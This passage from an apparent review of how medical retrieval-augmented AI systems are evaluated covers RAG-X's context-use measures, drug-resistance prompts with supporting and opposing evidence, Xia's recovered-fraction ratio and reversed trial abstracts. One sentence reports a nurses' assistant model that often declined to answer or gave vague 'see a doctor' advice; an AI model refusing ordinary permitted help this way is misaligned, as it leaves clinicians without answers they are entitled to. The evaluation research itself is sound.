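Even so, combining rewriting and filtering helped the smaller model, Llama. On a sample of 500 MedQA questions, it scored 67.2% without retrieval, 66.0% with 16 ordinary passages, and 76.2% with rewriting and filtering. On MedMCQA, it rose from 52.8% without retrieval to 64.8% with rewriting, filtering and 32 passages. The paper emphasises this 12-point gain, but ordinary retrieval with 32 passages already reached 62.0%, so rewriting and filtering added only 2.8 points.

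GPT-4o gained nothing on MedQA, where it scored 92.2% without documents. It gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, a much harder set of specialist questions. The December 2026 revision extends the test to nine models. All nine had higher average accuracy with the improved pipeline than with ordinary retrieval, but the two strongest did no better with that pipeline than without retrieval.

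The gains show that better passages can improve answers. However, rewriting the query makes it harder to tell whether the model used the evidence for any particular answer. The new query contains the model's first answer, so the search is likely to return passages that agree with that answer. If the final answer matches the passages, the model may only have repeated its first answer.

Better retrieval does not always improve the answers. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a small model. Two changes sharply improved its retrieval scores, but answer quality stayed flat. On questions from Kenya, the model's answers included the most key facts when it used no retrieval. The model often declined to answer or gave vague advice such as "see a doctor", which better passages do not fix.

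### RAG-X, an automated counterpart

Few developers can collect 80,000 expert judgements for every new system. RAG-X, a diagnostic framework released in March 2026, automates a similar analysis. It scores the retriever and the generator (the model that writes the answer) separately on information extraction, short-answer and multiple-choice tasks.

RAG-X's main addition is a set of measures called Context Utilization Efficiency (CUE), which sort responses by whether the retrieved context contained the answer and whether the response was correct. RAG-X applied them to Llama-3.1-8B with a dense retriever on GuidelineQA, a set of questions about clinical guidelines.

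| | Correct response | Incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer in the context** | Effective Use: 49.2% | Information Blindness: 8.5% |
| **Answer not in the context** | Lucky Guess: 33.9% | Remainder: about 8.5% |

By this count, 83.1% of the responses were correct, and about two in five of the correct ones had no support in the context. Many of these "Lucky Guess" responses probably came from parametric knowledge rather than luck.

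The developers give more prominence to the 14-point gap between the system's accuracy, 71%, and the share of questions for which the context contained the answer, 57.6%. This gap understates the number of unsupported correct answers, because each case of Information Blindness offsets one Lucky Guess. The accuracy of 71% also conflicts with the 83.1% implied by the table. Either the two figures use different criteria for a correct answer, or one of them is a mistake.

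Measured support also depends on who or what judges it. A language model gave the same system a score of 0.84 for adherence to the context, although the context lacked the answer to 42% of the questions. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* reports that 85.3% of correct answers had support in a summary of the cited page, compared with 59% for RAG-X. That paper's judge was a model from the same family as the system, so it may have been lenient.

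### Support without proof of use

The label "Effective Use" overstates what CUE can show. The published percentages fit a test of only 59 questions, with 29 cases of Effective Use, 20 Lucky Guesses, and five in each of the other two groups. By those counts, the model was right on 20 of 25 questions (80%) when the context lacked the answer and on 29 of 34 (85%) when the context contained it.

If the model could answer 80% of those 34 questions correctly without context, that could account for about 27 of the 29 cases of "Effective Use". The two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, so this is not an estimate of how often the model used the evidence. But nearly all the "Effective Use" could have been accidental agreement.

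The expert evaluation has the same limit. If a model recommended norepinephrine for septic shock from parametric knowledge and cited a passage that supported this, the experts would record a relevant passage, a good citation and a correct answer. Neither Kim and colleagues nor RAG-X changed the passages and repeated the questions.

CUE could narrow the possibilities with little extra work by also recording which Effective Use questions the model answers correctly in the closed-book condition.

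RAG-X also measures the exclusive hit rate, which is the share of questions for which a given passage is the only retrieved one that contains the answer. For the top-ranked passage in the GuidelineQA test, the rate was 10%. The answer often appeared in several passages, so a stricter test that removed or reversed only one of them might show no change in the model's answer even if the model relied on the evidence.

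### How often researchers check the evidence

Most evaluations do not go even this far. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a scoping review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covers 157 health care studies published or posted between January 2024 and May 2026.

| What the researchers evaluated | Studies | Share |
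|---|---|---|
| Quality of retrieval, separately from the answer | 47 | 29.9% |
| Whether retrieved evidence supported the output | 41 | 26.1% |
| Whether citations were correct | 12 | 7.6% |
| How the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 | 5.7% |

All 157 systems used retrieval, but in 70.1% of the studies the researchers did not evaluate it separately. If such a system gives a wrong answer, its developers can't easily tell whether to fix the search or the model. In 73.9% of the studies, the researchers did not check whether the evidence supported the output.

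The review calls the support checks "grounding and faithfulness" evaluation, but its definition requires only that the output agrees with the retrieved evidence and adds nothing unsupported. A study can meet that definition without testing whether the evidence affected the answer. The nine studies of conflicting evidence come closer to testing this, since a model can't agree with both sides.

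## Cancer drug resistance: answers with no evidence, the right evidence and opposing evidence

In *From Mutation to Medication*, Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026) asked models whether to give a patient a cancer drug that the patient's tumour resists. The prompt contained either no evidence, a statement describing the resistance, or a statement that a different mutation in the same gene makes tumours respond to treatment.

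### The mutation and the database

Some cancer drugs work only against tumours with a particular mutation, and another mutation in the same gene can stop them working. Lung tumours with the L858R mutation in the EGFR gene may respond to drugs that block the EGFR protein, such as gefitinib. Tumours with T790M, another EGFR mutation, resist gefitinib. A doctor therefore needs to know the exact mutation as well as the gene.

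The main test cases came from CIViC (Clinical Interpretation of Variants in Cancer), a free public database. Anyone can submit a summary of a published finding, and a trained editor reviews it before accepting it. By August 2022, 328 people had contributed and editors had accepted 4,022 entries (Krysiak, Danos and colleagues, *CIViCdb 2022*, 2022). Each entry draws on one publication and includes a short statement of the finding. A sample entry in CIViC's *Evidence Overview* describes a study of 178 lung cancer patients in which the T790M mutation led to gefitinib resistance.

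Curators also grade each entry by the type of study behind it. The table lists each level's definition from CIViC's *Evidence Level* and the number of resistance cases that Ashrafi and Daneshjou used at that level.

| Level | Typical basis | Resistance cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | Phase III trials, drug approvals or guidelines | 3 |
| B | Trials or other data, usually from more than five patients | 40 |
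| C | Reports of individual patients | 126 |
| D | Experiments in cells or animals | 143 |

Case reports and laboratory experiments account for 269 of the 312 resistance cases (86%). For comparison, there were 418 sensitivity cases, in which CIViC links the mutation to a response to the drug.

Each prompt described a 62-year-old with metastatic cancer, named the mutation and the proposed drug, and asked whether the drug was suitable for that mutation. The prompts gave no treatment history. The model chose "strongly recommend", "consider", "insufficient evidence" or "do not recommend". Ashrafi and Daneshjou counted either of the first two as an endorsement.

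The study tested nine models on these cases: four OpenAI models, two Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open models. It later added GPT-5. The full study covers 1,464 resistance cases from five databases, but the experiments with supplied evidence used only the CIViC cases.

### Why the endorsement rate needs a comparison

Without evidence, the nine models endorsed between 21.8% and 81.4% of the drugs in the resistance cases. Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest rate, but it also endorsed 82.3% of the drugs in the sensitivity cases, so its high rate doesn't show how it handled resistance in particular.

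Ashrafi and Daneshjou therefore compared resistance and sensitivity cases with the same gene and evidence level. Within each group, they subtracted the endorsement rate for resistance cases from the rate for sensitivity cases. They then averaged the differences, weighting each group by its number of resistance cases. If one group had 30 resistance cases and a difference of 10 points, and another had 10 resistance cases and a difference of 50 points, the average would be (30 × 10 + 10 × 50)/40, or 20 points.

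On this measure, Claude Opus 5 scored 39.7 points, GPT-5 38.9, and Qwen −2.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ashrafi and Daneshjou describe the measure as exploratory because they chose it after seeing the results of their preregistered test, which found a significant difference for only three of the nine models.

### The right evidence

In the oracle-evidence arm, the researchers asked the same questions again but added CIViC's statement about the patient's mutation and drug to the prompt, labelled "Retrieved literature context". They ran this arm on the seven models accessed through companies' servers, and later on GPT-5. These are the results for the resistance cases.

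| Model | Endorsed, no evidence (%) | Endorsed, resistance statement (%) | Strongly recommended, no evidence (%) | Strongly recommended, resistance statement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.8 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.3 | 14.4 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.6 | 18.3 | 22.8 | 3.5 |
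| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 1.6 |

With the contrary evidence in the prompt, all seven models endorsed fewer of the drugs, but they still endorsed 6.1% to 23.1% of them. GPT-5 endorsed 15.1%. Most of the remaining endorsements were hedged, with "consider" making up 63% to 98% of them, depending on the model. GPT-4o chose "consider" for 54 of the 55 drugs it endorsed.

In the sensitivity cases, where the added statement favoured the drug, endorsement rose for six of the seven models, so they had not simply become more cautious. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 79.4% to 95.2%. Gemini was the exception, falling slightly from 69.4% to 68.2%.

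The remaining endorsements don't necessarily show that the models ignored the evidence. If the only sign of resistance is an experiment on cells, a doctor might reasonably still consider the drug, perhaps within a trial. A second database, OncoKB, had assessments for 175 of the 312 resistance cases and listed resistance to the same drug in only 41. With no evidence in the prompt, Claude Opus 5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini each endorsed one drug across those 41 cases, and o4-mini endorsed none. Some of the apparent failures in the full set may therefore be disagreements with weak CIViC entries. No clinicians reviewed the cases, so the study can't separate sensible hedging from error.

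Ashrafi and Daneshjou call this arm an upper bound on what perfect retrieval could deliver, and "close to an answer key". They score the answer against the same CIViC entry that supplies the statement in the prompt. A working system would first have to find that entry, and might return others that conflict with it. Results could still exceed the bound, because several studies that agree could influence a model's answer more than one case report does.

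### The opposing evidence

The fall in endorsement could still be partly due to having literature in the prompt, regardless of its content. To check this, the researchers kept the evidence block but replaced the resistance statement with one linking a different mutation in the same gene to a drug response. For a patient with T790M, the new statement might be that tumours with L858R respond to treatment.

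Unlike a counterfactual passage, the statement in this control is presumably true, but it doesn't apply to the patient's mutation, and the selection rule did not require it to be about the same drug. The instructions were to judge the specific mutation, not the gene in general, so a model that follows them carefully should not become more likely to endorse the drug.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did endorse drugs more often when given the sensitising statement. Of the 312 cases, it endorsed the drug in 139 (44.6%) with no evidence, 164 (52.6%) with the sensitising statement and 57 (18.3%) with the resistance statement.

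- **No evidence to resistance statement: 18.3 − 44.6 = −26.3 points.** This is the total effect of adding the correct evidence. It combines the effect of the content with any effect of having an evidence block at all.
- **No evidence to sensitising statement: 52.6 − 44.6 = +8.0 points.** This is the total effect of adding the inapplicable evidence, and it includes the same effect of having a block.
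- **Sensitising to resistance statement: 18.3 − 52.6 = −34.3 points.** Both prompts contain a block, so this measures the effect of exchanging one statement for the other.

The difference of 34.3 points is good evidence that the content mattered. It overstates the effect of the resistance statement alone, because the other prompt had pushed the model in the opposite direction. To separate the effect of the content from the effect of adding a block of text, the experiment would have needed a placebo, such as an abstract about wound dressings. If a placebo had lowered endorsement by 5 points, then relative to that level the resistance content would account for a fall of 21.3 points and the sensitising content for a rise of 13.

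The 8-point rise is less certain than the fall. In three repeat runs without evidence and with some randomness in the output, Haiku endorsed between 42.3% and 47.1% of the drugs, so 52.6% is outside its usual variation. But every case with the same gene received the same sensitising statement, so the 312 prompts contained at most 28 different statements, and a few of these could have produced most of the rise.

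The same three comparisons, in percentage points, give a mixed picture for the other models.

| Model | None to sensitising | None to resistance | Sensitising to resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | −10.6 | −13.1 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | −4.5 | −20.9 | −16.4 |
| GPT-4o | −9.6 | −36.6 | −27.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.6 | −49.3 | −47.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −5.1 | −13.4 | −8.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +8.0 | −26.3 | −34.3 |
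| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −25.0 | −23.4 | +1.6 |

The whole change in GPT-4o-mini's endorsement depended on which statement it received. For o4-mini and Gemini, the sensitising statement lowered endorsement about as much as the resistance statement did. Without the sensitising statement as a control, Gemini's 23.4-point fall would have looked like a response to the resistance finding.

Ashrafi and Daneshjou conclude that the presence of a block explains essentially all of Gemini's change. However, Gemini's endorsement rate barely changed in the sensitivity cases, where the prompt also gained a block. If any added text made Gemini less likely to endorse the drug, the rate should have dropped there too, unless the favourable content offset the effect. Gemini may instead have responded to the content, treating a sensitising statement about a different mutation as a sign that the literature did not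 support the drug for this patient. A placebo would help decide between these explanations.

Haiku's result is more worrying for the design of real systems, because a search for the patient's gene could easily return studies of other mutations in that gene. Those studies would be genuine and on the right topic, but could still push the model towards the wrong drug.

### Conclusions without evidence

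The models could often identify the resistance when asked about it directly. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each model whether the mutation was associated with resistance to the drug, and the seven models answered yes in 63.5% to 88.5% of the resistance cases. GPT-4o-mini answered yes most often (88.5%), yet it endorsed the drug in 78.3% of the cases where it had answered yes. Claude Opus 5 endorsed the drug in 9.9% of its own yes cases.

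The resistance statement may therefore have worked partly as a reminder, without telling the model anything new.

A further experiment left out the literature and instead reminded the model that it had already answered the question about resistance, quoting its answer. Over all 312 cases, this reminder lowered GPT-4o-mini's endorsement rate from 72.4% to 2.2%, whereas the CIViC statement had lowered it only to 23.1%. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 also endorsed fewer drugs after the reminder than after the CIViC statement. For the other three models, the CIViC statement lowered endorsement more.

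The researchers then reversed the quotation. When the model had answered that the mutation confers resistance, they wrote in the prompt that it had said the mutation does not confer resistance.

| Model | Endorsed, no quotation (%) | Endorsed, true answer quoted (%) | Endorsed, reversed answer quoted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 0.9 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.3 | 0.0 | 94.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.6 | 2.4 | 77.0 |
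| Claude Opus 5 | 9.9 | 2.6 | 17.6 |

The quotation came with an instruction to reflect the evidence for the specific mutation. On its own, that instruction changed endorsement by less than one point on average, so the quoted conclusion produced the effect.

The oracle-evidence arm can't fully show whether models weigh the evidence or defer to the study's conclusion, because CIViC statements usually include both. A model doing either would stop endorsing the drug. Researchers could separate the two by giving models patient numbers and outcomes without the conclusion, or by keeping the conclusion and varying the quality of the study. The quotation experiment is only a partial comparison, because models may treat a claim about their own earlier answer differently from a claim in the literature.

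### Four conditions on the same questions

The genomic study also did not test the model with the results of a real search. *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations* (Jun, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) tested a working search over another of the five databases. The system reached up to 95% accuracy on synthetic questions and 93% on questions from practising oncologists. Those scores reflect retrieval as well as the model's answers, but they do not show how close the system came to the accuracy its model could reach with the right entry already in the prompt.

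Xia tests a model on the same questions in four conditions: with no evidence, with only the passages that annotators marked as necessary (oracle evidence), with a long collection of passages that includes the relevant ones (full context), and with a few passages that a search selects from that collection (retrieved evidence).

The prompt instructions, the scoring and the model's settings stay the same throughout. Comparing full context with retrieved evidence shows whether the search helps by removing irrelevant text or hurts by leaving out information needed to answer the question.

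Xia then calculates how much of the possible benefit a realistic prompt delivers:

R = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

S_no is the score without evidence, S_oracle is the score with oracle evidence, and S_c is the score with a realistic prompt, which contains either the full context or retrieved evidence. The numerator is the gain from the realistic prompt, and the denominator is the gain from the oracle evidence. R is 0 if the realistic prompt adds nothing and 1 if it does as well as the oracle evidence. Deka and Singh's recovered share has the same form, but they calculated it for each claim from a classifier's probabilities, whereas Xia uses average scores for groups of similar questions.

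The two systems in the earlier example both score 0.60 with context, but score 0.10 and 0.50 without it. We now also assume that both would score 0.80 with oracle evidence.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence (S_no) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Context (S_c) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Oracle evidence (S_oracle) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gain from context | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Possible gain | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| **Recovered fraction (R)** | **0.71** | **0.33** |

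System 1 gets 71% of the benefit that the evidence could provide, and System 2 gets 33%. The difference would matter when the evidence is new, because most of System 2's score comes from prior knowledge.

The raw gain from context also doesn't measure how much of the possible benefit a system recovers. If two systems each gain 0.30, but oracle evidence would add 0.40 in one and 0.80 in the other, the first recovers 75% and the second 37.5%.

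### What Xia found on general questions

Xia tested synthetic questions and two sets of general-knowledge questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require the model to combine facts from different passages. None of the questions were medical. Five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters produced 18,000 answers. The table gives the range of recovered fractions across the five models.

| Questions | Full context | Retrieved evidence |
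|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.52–0.76 | 0.84–1.00 |
| HotpotQA | 0.72–0.91 | 0.54–0.64 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.37–0.61 | 0.22–0.38 |

On the synthetic questions, the models did much better with a few retrieved passages than with the whole collection. In a larger synthetic test with full context, Qwen2.5-14B's recovered fraction fell from 0.999 at about 4,000 tokens to 0.163 at about 32,000. At the longest length, it recovered almost nothing unless the evidence was in the last fifth of the prompt.

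On the other two sets, full context did better. The search selected three passages by matching words and often missed one of the facts needed to answer the question. Supplying 16 passages from stronger searches narrowed the gap, and nearly closed it for one model on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The low recovered fractions with retrieved evidence are therefore partly due to the poor search.

The protocol has no placebo and no opposing evidence, so Haiku's response to the sensitising statement would not show up in Xia's four conditions.

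### When the ratio breaks down

The recovered fraction is meaningful only if oracle evidence improves the score (S_oracle > S_no). If the two scores are equal, the formula divides by zero. If oracle evidence lowers the score, the ratio is misleading. For example, if a model scores 0.947 without evidence, 0.940 with oracle evidence and 0.933 with retrieved evidence, the formula gives (−0.014)/(−0.007) = 2, even though retrieval lowered the score.

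Medical exams come close to this situation, since the best models already score about 95% on MedQA without documents. Even a 9-billion-parameter model that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested beat GPT-4's 2023 score of 86.1%. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) notes that retrieval can add only a few more points, which is about as much as a score varies from run to run.

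A small positive denominator satisfies Xia's condition but makes the recovered fraction unstable. Suppose oracle evidence raises a MedQA score from 0.947 to 0.957 and retrieved evidence raises it to 0.952. The recovered fraction is then 0.005/0.010, or 0.5. MedQA has 1,273 questions, so six more right answers with retrieved evidence would bring the fraction close to 1, and six fewer would bring it close to 0.

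The ratio can also fall outside the range 0 to 1 when the denominator is large. Suppose a search returned only the sensitising statements from the genomic study, and every refusal to endorse a resisted drug counted as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 would score 55.4% without evidence, 47.4% with these statements and 81.7% with the resistance statements, which gives a recovered fraction of −0.30. Gemini's fraction would be 1.07, an excellent score obtained with evidence about the wrong mutation. Xia limits the values to between 0 and 1 in the summaries but publishes the original values separately, because the extremes can reveal problems of this kind.

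Xia leaves out any group of questions for which oracle evidence does not help. On 200 HotpotQA questions, this rule removed 9 or 10 of the 38 groups for each of the three main models. All of the removed groups contained comparison questions, on which the models already scored between 0.70 and 0.78 without evidence. The 38 groups averaged about five questions each, so one or two answers could change whether a group was removed. With 500 questions, the rule removed only 3 to 8 of 46 groups, so chance probably explains some of the earlier exclusions.

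The exclusions also limit the average to questions on which evidence helped, which could be a small minority on a medical exam. Xia therefore reports the ordinary scores for all questions as well.

Another option is to sort the questions by whether the model answers them correctly without evidence. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) did this for small models on general questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without evidence. With oracle evidence, it answered 14.6% of the remaining questions correctly but got 41.6% of those it had previously answered correctly wrong. The net gain is 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6, or about 4.2 percentage points. Unlike the recovered fraction, this split still works when the total gain is zero.

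The oracle passages may not have supported the correct answers, which would weaken Pandey's interpretation of the results as a severe failure to use evidence. A passage only had to contain the words of the correct answer to count as oracle evidence. For example, if the answer to a question was "France", a passage about cheese made in France would qualify. The passages came from about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet 75.6% of the questions had a match, so many of the matches were probably accidental. The CIViC statements are much more relevant, because each one describes the mutation and drug in the question.

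## Oncology trial abstracts with parts removed and results reversed

The two CIViC statements in the resistance experiment differed in both their conclusions and the mutations they described. Windisch and colleagues instead reversed the result within the same document. Their study, published in *JMIR AI* in July 2026, used the abstracts of 250 cancer trials published in seven leading journals between 2005 and 2023.

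Each trial compared two groups of patients and had one primary endpoint, the outcome chosen in advance to decide whether the treatment worked. Trials that met their endpoint were labeled positive, and the rest negative. The labels come from *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026), by the same research group. Two people classified the trials independently and agreed on 243 of the 250 before discussing the rest. Of the 250 trials, 146 were positive, so a model that always answered "positive" would be right 58.4% of the time.

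### Five versions of each trial

Windisch asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether each trial had met its primary endpoint. The only permitted answers were POSITIVE and NEGATIVE. Each model saw every trial in five versions:

- the title and abstract
- the title only
- the DOI only
- the title and abstract with the result reversed
- the reversed title and abstract together with the paper's original DOI

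The first three versions use progressive content removal, in which researchers remove more and more of a document to test how well a model performs without the removed content. The last version is an identifier-text conflict, because the text reports the opposite result from the paper that the DOI identifies.

This invented trial shows the kind of edit that reverses a result.

| Part | Original | Reversed |
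|---|---|---|
| Title | Drug X or chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer | Unchanged |
| Methods | The primary endpoint was overall survival | Unchanged |
| Results, primary endpoint | Survival was significantly longer with drug X (p = 0.003) | Survival was not significantly longer with drug X (p = 0.43) |
| Results, side effects | Severe side effects were less common with drug X | Unchanged |
| Conclusions | Drug X improved survival | Drug X did not improve survival |

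All 250 trials needed changes to both the Results and the Conclusions. Only 13 titles and four Methods sections needed any.

### Removal and reversal give different answers

The table shows the accuracy of each model. For the reversed abstracts, the correct answer is the opposite of the original label.

| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
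| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Reversed title and abstract | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Reversed title and abstract, original DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Gemini answered correctly for 88% of the trials from the title alone and for 96% with the abstract. It was therefore right both times for at least 84% of them (88 + 96 − 100), and adding the abstract did not change its answer for those trials. This suggests that Gemini needed the abstract for only a few trials. But when Windisch reversed the result reported in the abstract, Gemini's answers matched the reversed result almost every time, which shows that it used the abstract even though it could often answer correctly without it.

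Windisch also defines a flip rate, the share of trials for which a model's answer differs between the original and the reversed abstract. The accuracies limit the flip rate to a narrow range, because a model that is right about one version and wrong about the other has given the same answer twice. GPT-5.2 was wrong on about 4% of the original abstracts and 1% of the reversed ones, so it gave the same answer twice for between 3% and 5% of the trials, and its flip rate was between 95% and 97%. The same calculation gives 94% to 98% for Gemini and 93% to 99% for Claude.

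The flip rate is a better measure of evidence use than accuracy because it compares a model's answers to two versions of the same trial abstract. But it can mislead on its own, since a model that misreads both versions counts as having flipped.

### Clues in the title

Some titles reveal the result, but too few to explain the title-only scores. Windisch had to edit 5.2% of the titles to reverse the outcome. If a model got all of those right and answered "positive" for every other trial, it would score about 61%, far below the observed 79% to 88%. Even fewer titles state results in general medical journals. *Content and form of original research articles in general major medical journals* found that at most 2% of the titles it sampled from each of the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* did so.

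The rest of the gap could come from memory of the trial or from parametric knowledge of the drug, because the title names the treatment and the disease. For example, one of the negative trials tested oblimersen for advanced melanoma. A model that had learned only that oblimersen never became a standard melanoma treatment could guess that the trial had failed.

Models can sometimes predict results they have probably never seen. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, gave models two versions of a recent abstract, one with an altered result. The models picked out the original 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for human experts, and the researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. Accuracy fell sharply when the models saw only the altered sentences, so they were using the background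 and methods to judge which result was more likely. A title contains some of the same clues, though much less information.

Direct evidence that models recognise trials also comes from *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026), which gave four newer models descriptions of the designs of 675 phase 3 cancer trials, without titles or registry numbers. The models returned the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. Nobody could guess an eight-digit number from a study design, so the models must have learned about these trials in training.

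Fezzi also asked the models to predict whether each trial would run to completion or stop early. The score was the AUC, the chance that a model rates a completed trial as more likely to finish than a stopped one, and guessing gives 0.5. With only the registry number and title, the models scored 0.72 to 0.89, each within 0.016 of its score with nearly the whole record. On 136 trials that the registry first listed as finished or stopped after GPT-5.5's training cutoff, they scored 0.57 to 0.72 with most of the record but no title. Scores would drop like this if the models had relied on memory, but the later trials also differed in kind and may have been harder to predict. Predicting completion also differs from predicting success, since only 15.7% of the stopped trials in the wider dataset gave poor efficacy as the reason. Given these results, memory probably contributed to Windisch's title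 scores, but it is unclear how much.

### Clues in the DOI

A DOI contains no medical information, so any success with it might look like proof of memory. The DOIs did help the models distinguish positive from negative trials. GPT-5.2 answered "positive" for 76% of the positive trials and 45% of the negative ones, and these shares would be about equal if the DOI carried no information about the result. The gap between the two shares was 30 points for Gemini and 26 for Claude. The effect looks weaker when accuracy is compared with the 58.4% baseline, because the 95% confidence intervals for Gemini and Claude (57% to 69%) include that baseline.

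However, a DOI often reveals the journal, and journals differ in how many negative trials they publish. *Balancing the Positives and Negatives* (Vipler, Arnet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,600 randomised trials in five general medical journals. Negative trials made up 22% of those in the *Lancet* but 51% in the *BMJ* and *JAMA*. In oncology, *Impact factor and citation metrics in phase III cancer trials* (Abi Jaoude, Kouzy and colleagues, 2021) found that trials meeting their primary endpoint tended to appear in journals with higher impact factors.

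Differences of this size could produce the whole signal. Suppose one journal publishes 75 positive and 25 negative trials, and another publishes 50 of each. A model that answers "positive" for the first journal and "negative" for the second will call 60% of the positive trials positive (75 of 125) but only 33% of the negative ones (25 of 75). The model produces this 27-point gap without having memorized any of the trials. Windisch suggests swapping DOIs between papers, or inventing DOIs that match the real ones in publisher and year. If a model answered just as accurately with an invented DOI, it would be relying on the journal or the date.

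### A conflict between DOI and text

Adding the original DOI to the reversed abstract left GPT-5.2's accuracy at 0.99 and lowered Gemini's and Claude's by 0.01 each. Windisch interprets the drops as occasional interference from what the models associate with the DOI. But 0.01 is only two or three of the 250 trials, and rerunning the same prompts could produce a difference that large because the models ran at default settings, which allow some randomness.

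Gemini's errors don't quite fit the idea that it remembered the trials either. If it had, its answers should have shifted towards the original result whichever way the result was reversed. With the DOI present, its errors rose from about four to eight among the 104 negative trials rewritten as positive, but it made none on the positive trials rewritten as negative. Gemini also answered "negative" for more than half of the trials when it saw only the DOI, so DOIs may simply make it more likely to give that answer. Using a DOI from an unrelated trial would test this.

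### Were the reversed abstracts clearer?

GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored slightly higher on the false results than on the true ones, possibly because the edited sentences stated the outcome more plainly than the originals.

Some of the original abstracts did not clearly report the primary endpoint. For these, Koechli and colleagues consulted the full paper or the protocol, which the models could not do. They also tested an older model, GPT-o1, and examined ten trials that it misclassified from the Conclusions alone but classified correctly from the title and full abstract. In six of the ten, the Conclusions did not mention the primary endpoint. Windisch edited the Conclusions of every trial, and reversing these six may have meant adding a direct statement that the original lacked.

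The evidence is weak, because GPT-5.2's improvement amounts to about seven trials and Claude did slightly worse on the reversed abstracts. Having readers rate the clarity of both versions without knowing which was the original would help settle the question. *RAG-Stress* (2026) shows how to check edits on a larger scale. Its annotators examined 1,000 altered passages for fluency, support for the new answer and traces of the old one, among other things, and 88.1% passed every check.

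### Why this test favours evidence use

These results are much better than those from the drug resistance experiment, in which models still endorsed 6% to 23% of the drugs after reading that the tumour was resistant to them. Models in that experiment had to decide what a finding meant for a patient, while Windisch's only had to report the finding.

GPT-o1 classified 92% of the trials correctly from the Conclusions alone, so a sentence or two was usually enough to identify the finding. Since Windisch reversed the Results and Conclusions together, the models may have followed the Conclusions without considering the reported data. Reversing only one of the two sections would show which one determined the answer.

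Models follow false text less consistently when the question is about medicine itself. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six open models 920 yes/no health questions, such as whether vaping is harmful. The models' average accuracy was 82% with no document and 43% with one web page that supported the wrong answer. They therefore went against the page much more often than Windisch's models went against the reversed abstract, which was at most 5% of the time. The models and texts also differed, so the type of question may not explain the whole difference.

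Windisch's models also received only one document. When Han and colleagues supplied two web pages with opposite answers, average accuracy was 83% with the correct page first and 71% with it second. Reversing the order changed between 11% and 25% of the answers, depending on the model. A search often returns several passages that disagree, and a clinical answer may require combining several trials. Near-perfect scores on single abstracts are weak evidence of how well a model would handle either situation.

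### Testing a clinical system this way

To apply the method to a clinical RAG system, a researcher could choose a treatment question that depends largely on one trial and replace that trial's abstract in the corpus with a copy that reverses the results. The researcher would then ask the question and record which passages reached the model. If the answer stayed the same, the record would show whether the search had missed the reversed abstract or the model had received it.

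A guideline or review in the same corpus may repeat the original result, so the researcher would need one version with the result reversed only in the trial abstract and another with it reversed in every passage that reports it. The researcher should also run each version with the passages in different orders.

The test would need controls that Windisch did not include. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), which rewrites clinical notes to support a different diagnosis code, uses an irrelevant edit of the same length and a change of order as controls. Repeating the unedited prompt would show how often answers change by chance.

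Testing models on recent trials would reduce the role of memory, but only if the outcomes became known after the models' training ended. The date a registry posts results is a poor guide to when the outcomes became known. The models Fezzi tested could name 36% to 66% of the trials with results posted from 2025 onwards. Almost all the trials in that group had finished before the training cutoffs of the two highest-scoring models.

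The scoring would have to change as well. Windisch could count every flip as correct because the models only had to report what was in the text. A clinical test needs separate scores for cases where the recommendation should change, such as a large new trial that overturns older evidence, and cases where it should not, such as one falsified abstract that contradicts several sound trials.

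## Drug doses and exam questions with altered evidence

Windisch's models were right to follow a reversed abstract, but when a question is about medicine itself, following an altered passage leads to a wrong answer. *How faithful are RAG models?* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) changed numbers, including drug doses, by increasing amounts to study this kind of conflict. *RAG-Stress* (October 2026) edited one statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer to an exam question.

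### Changing a dose by degrees

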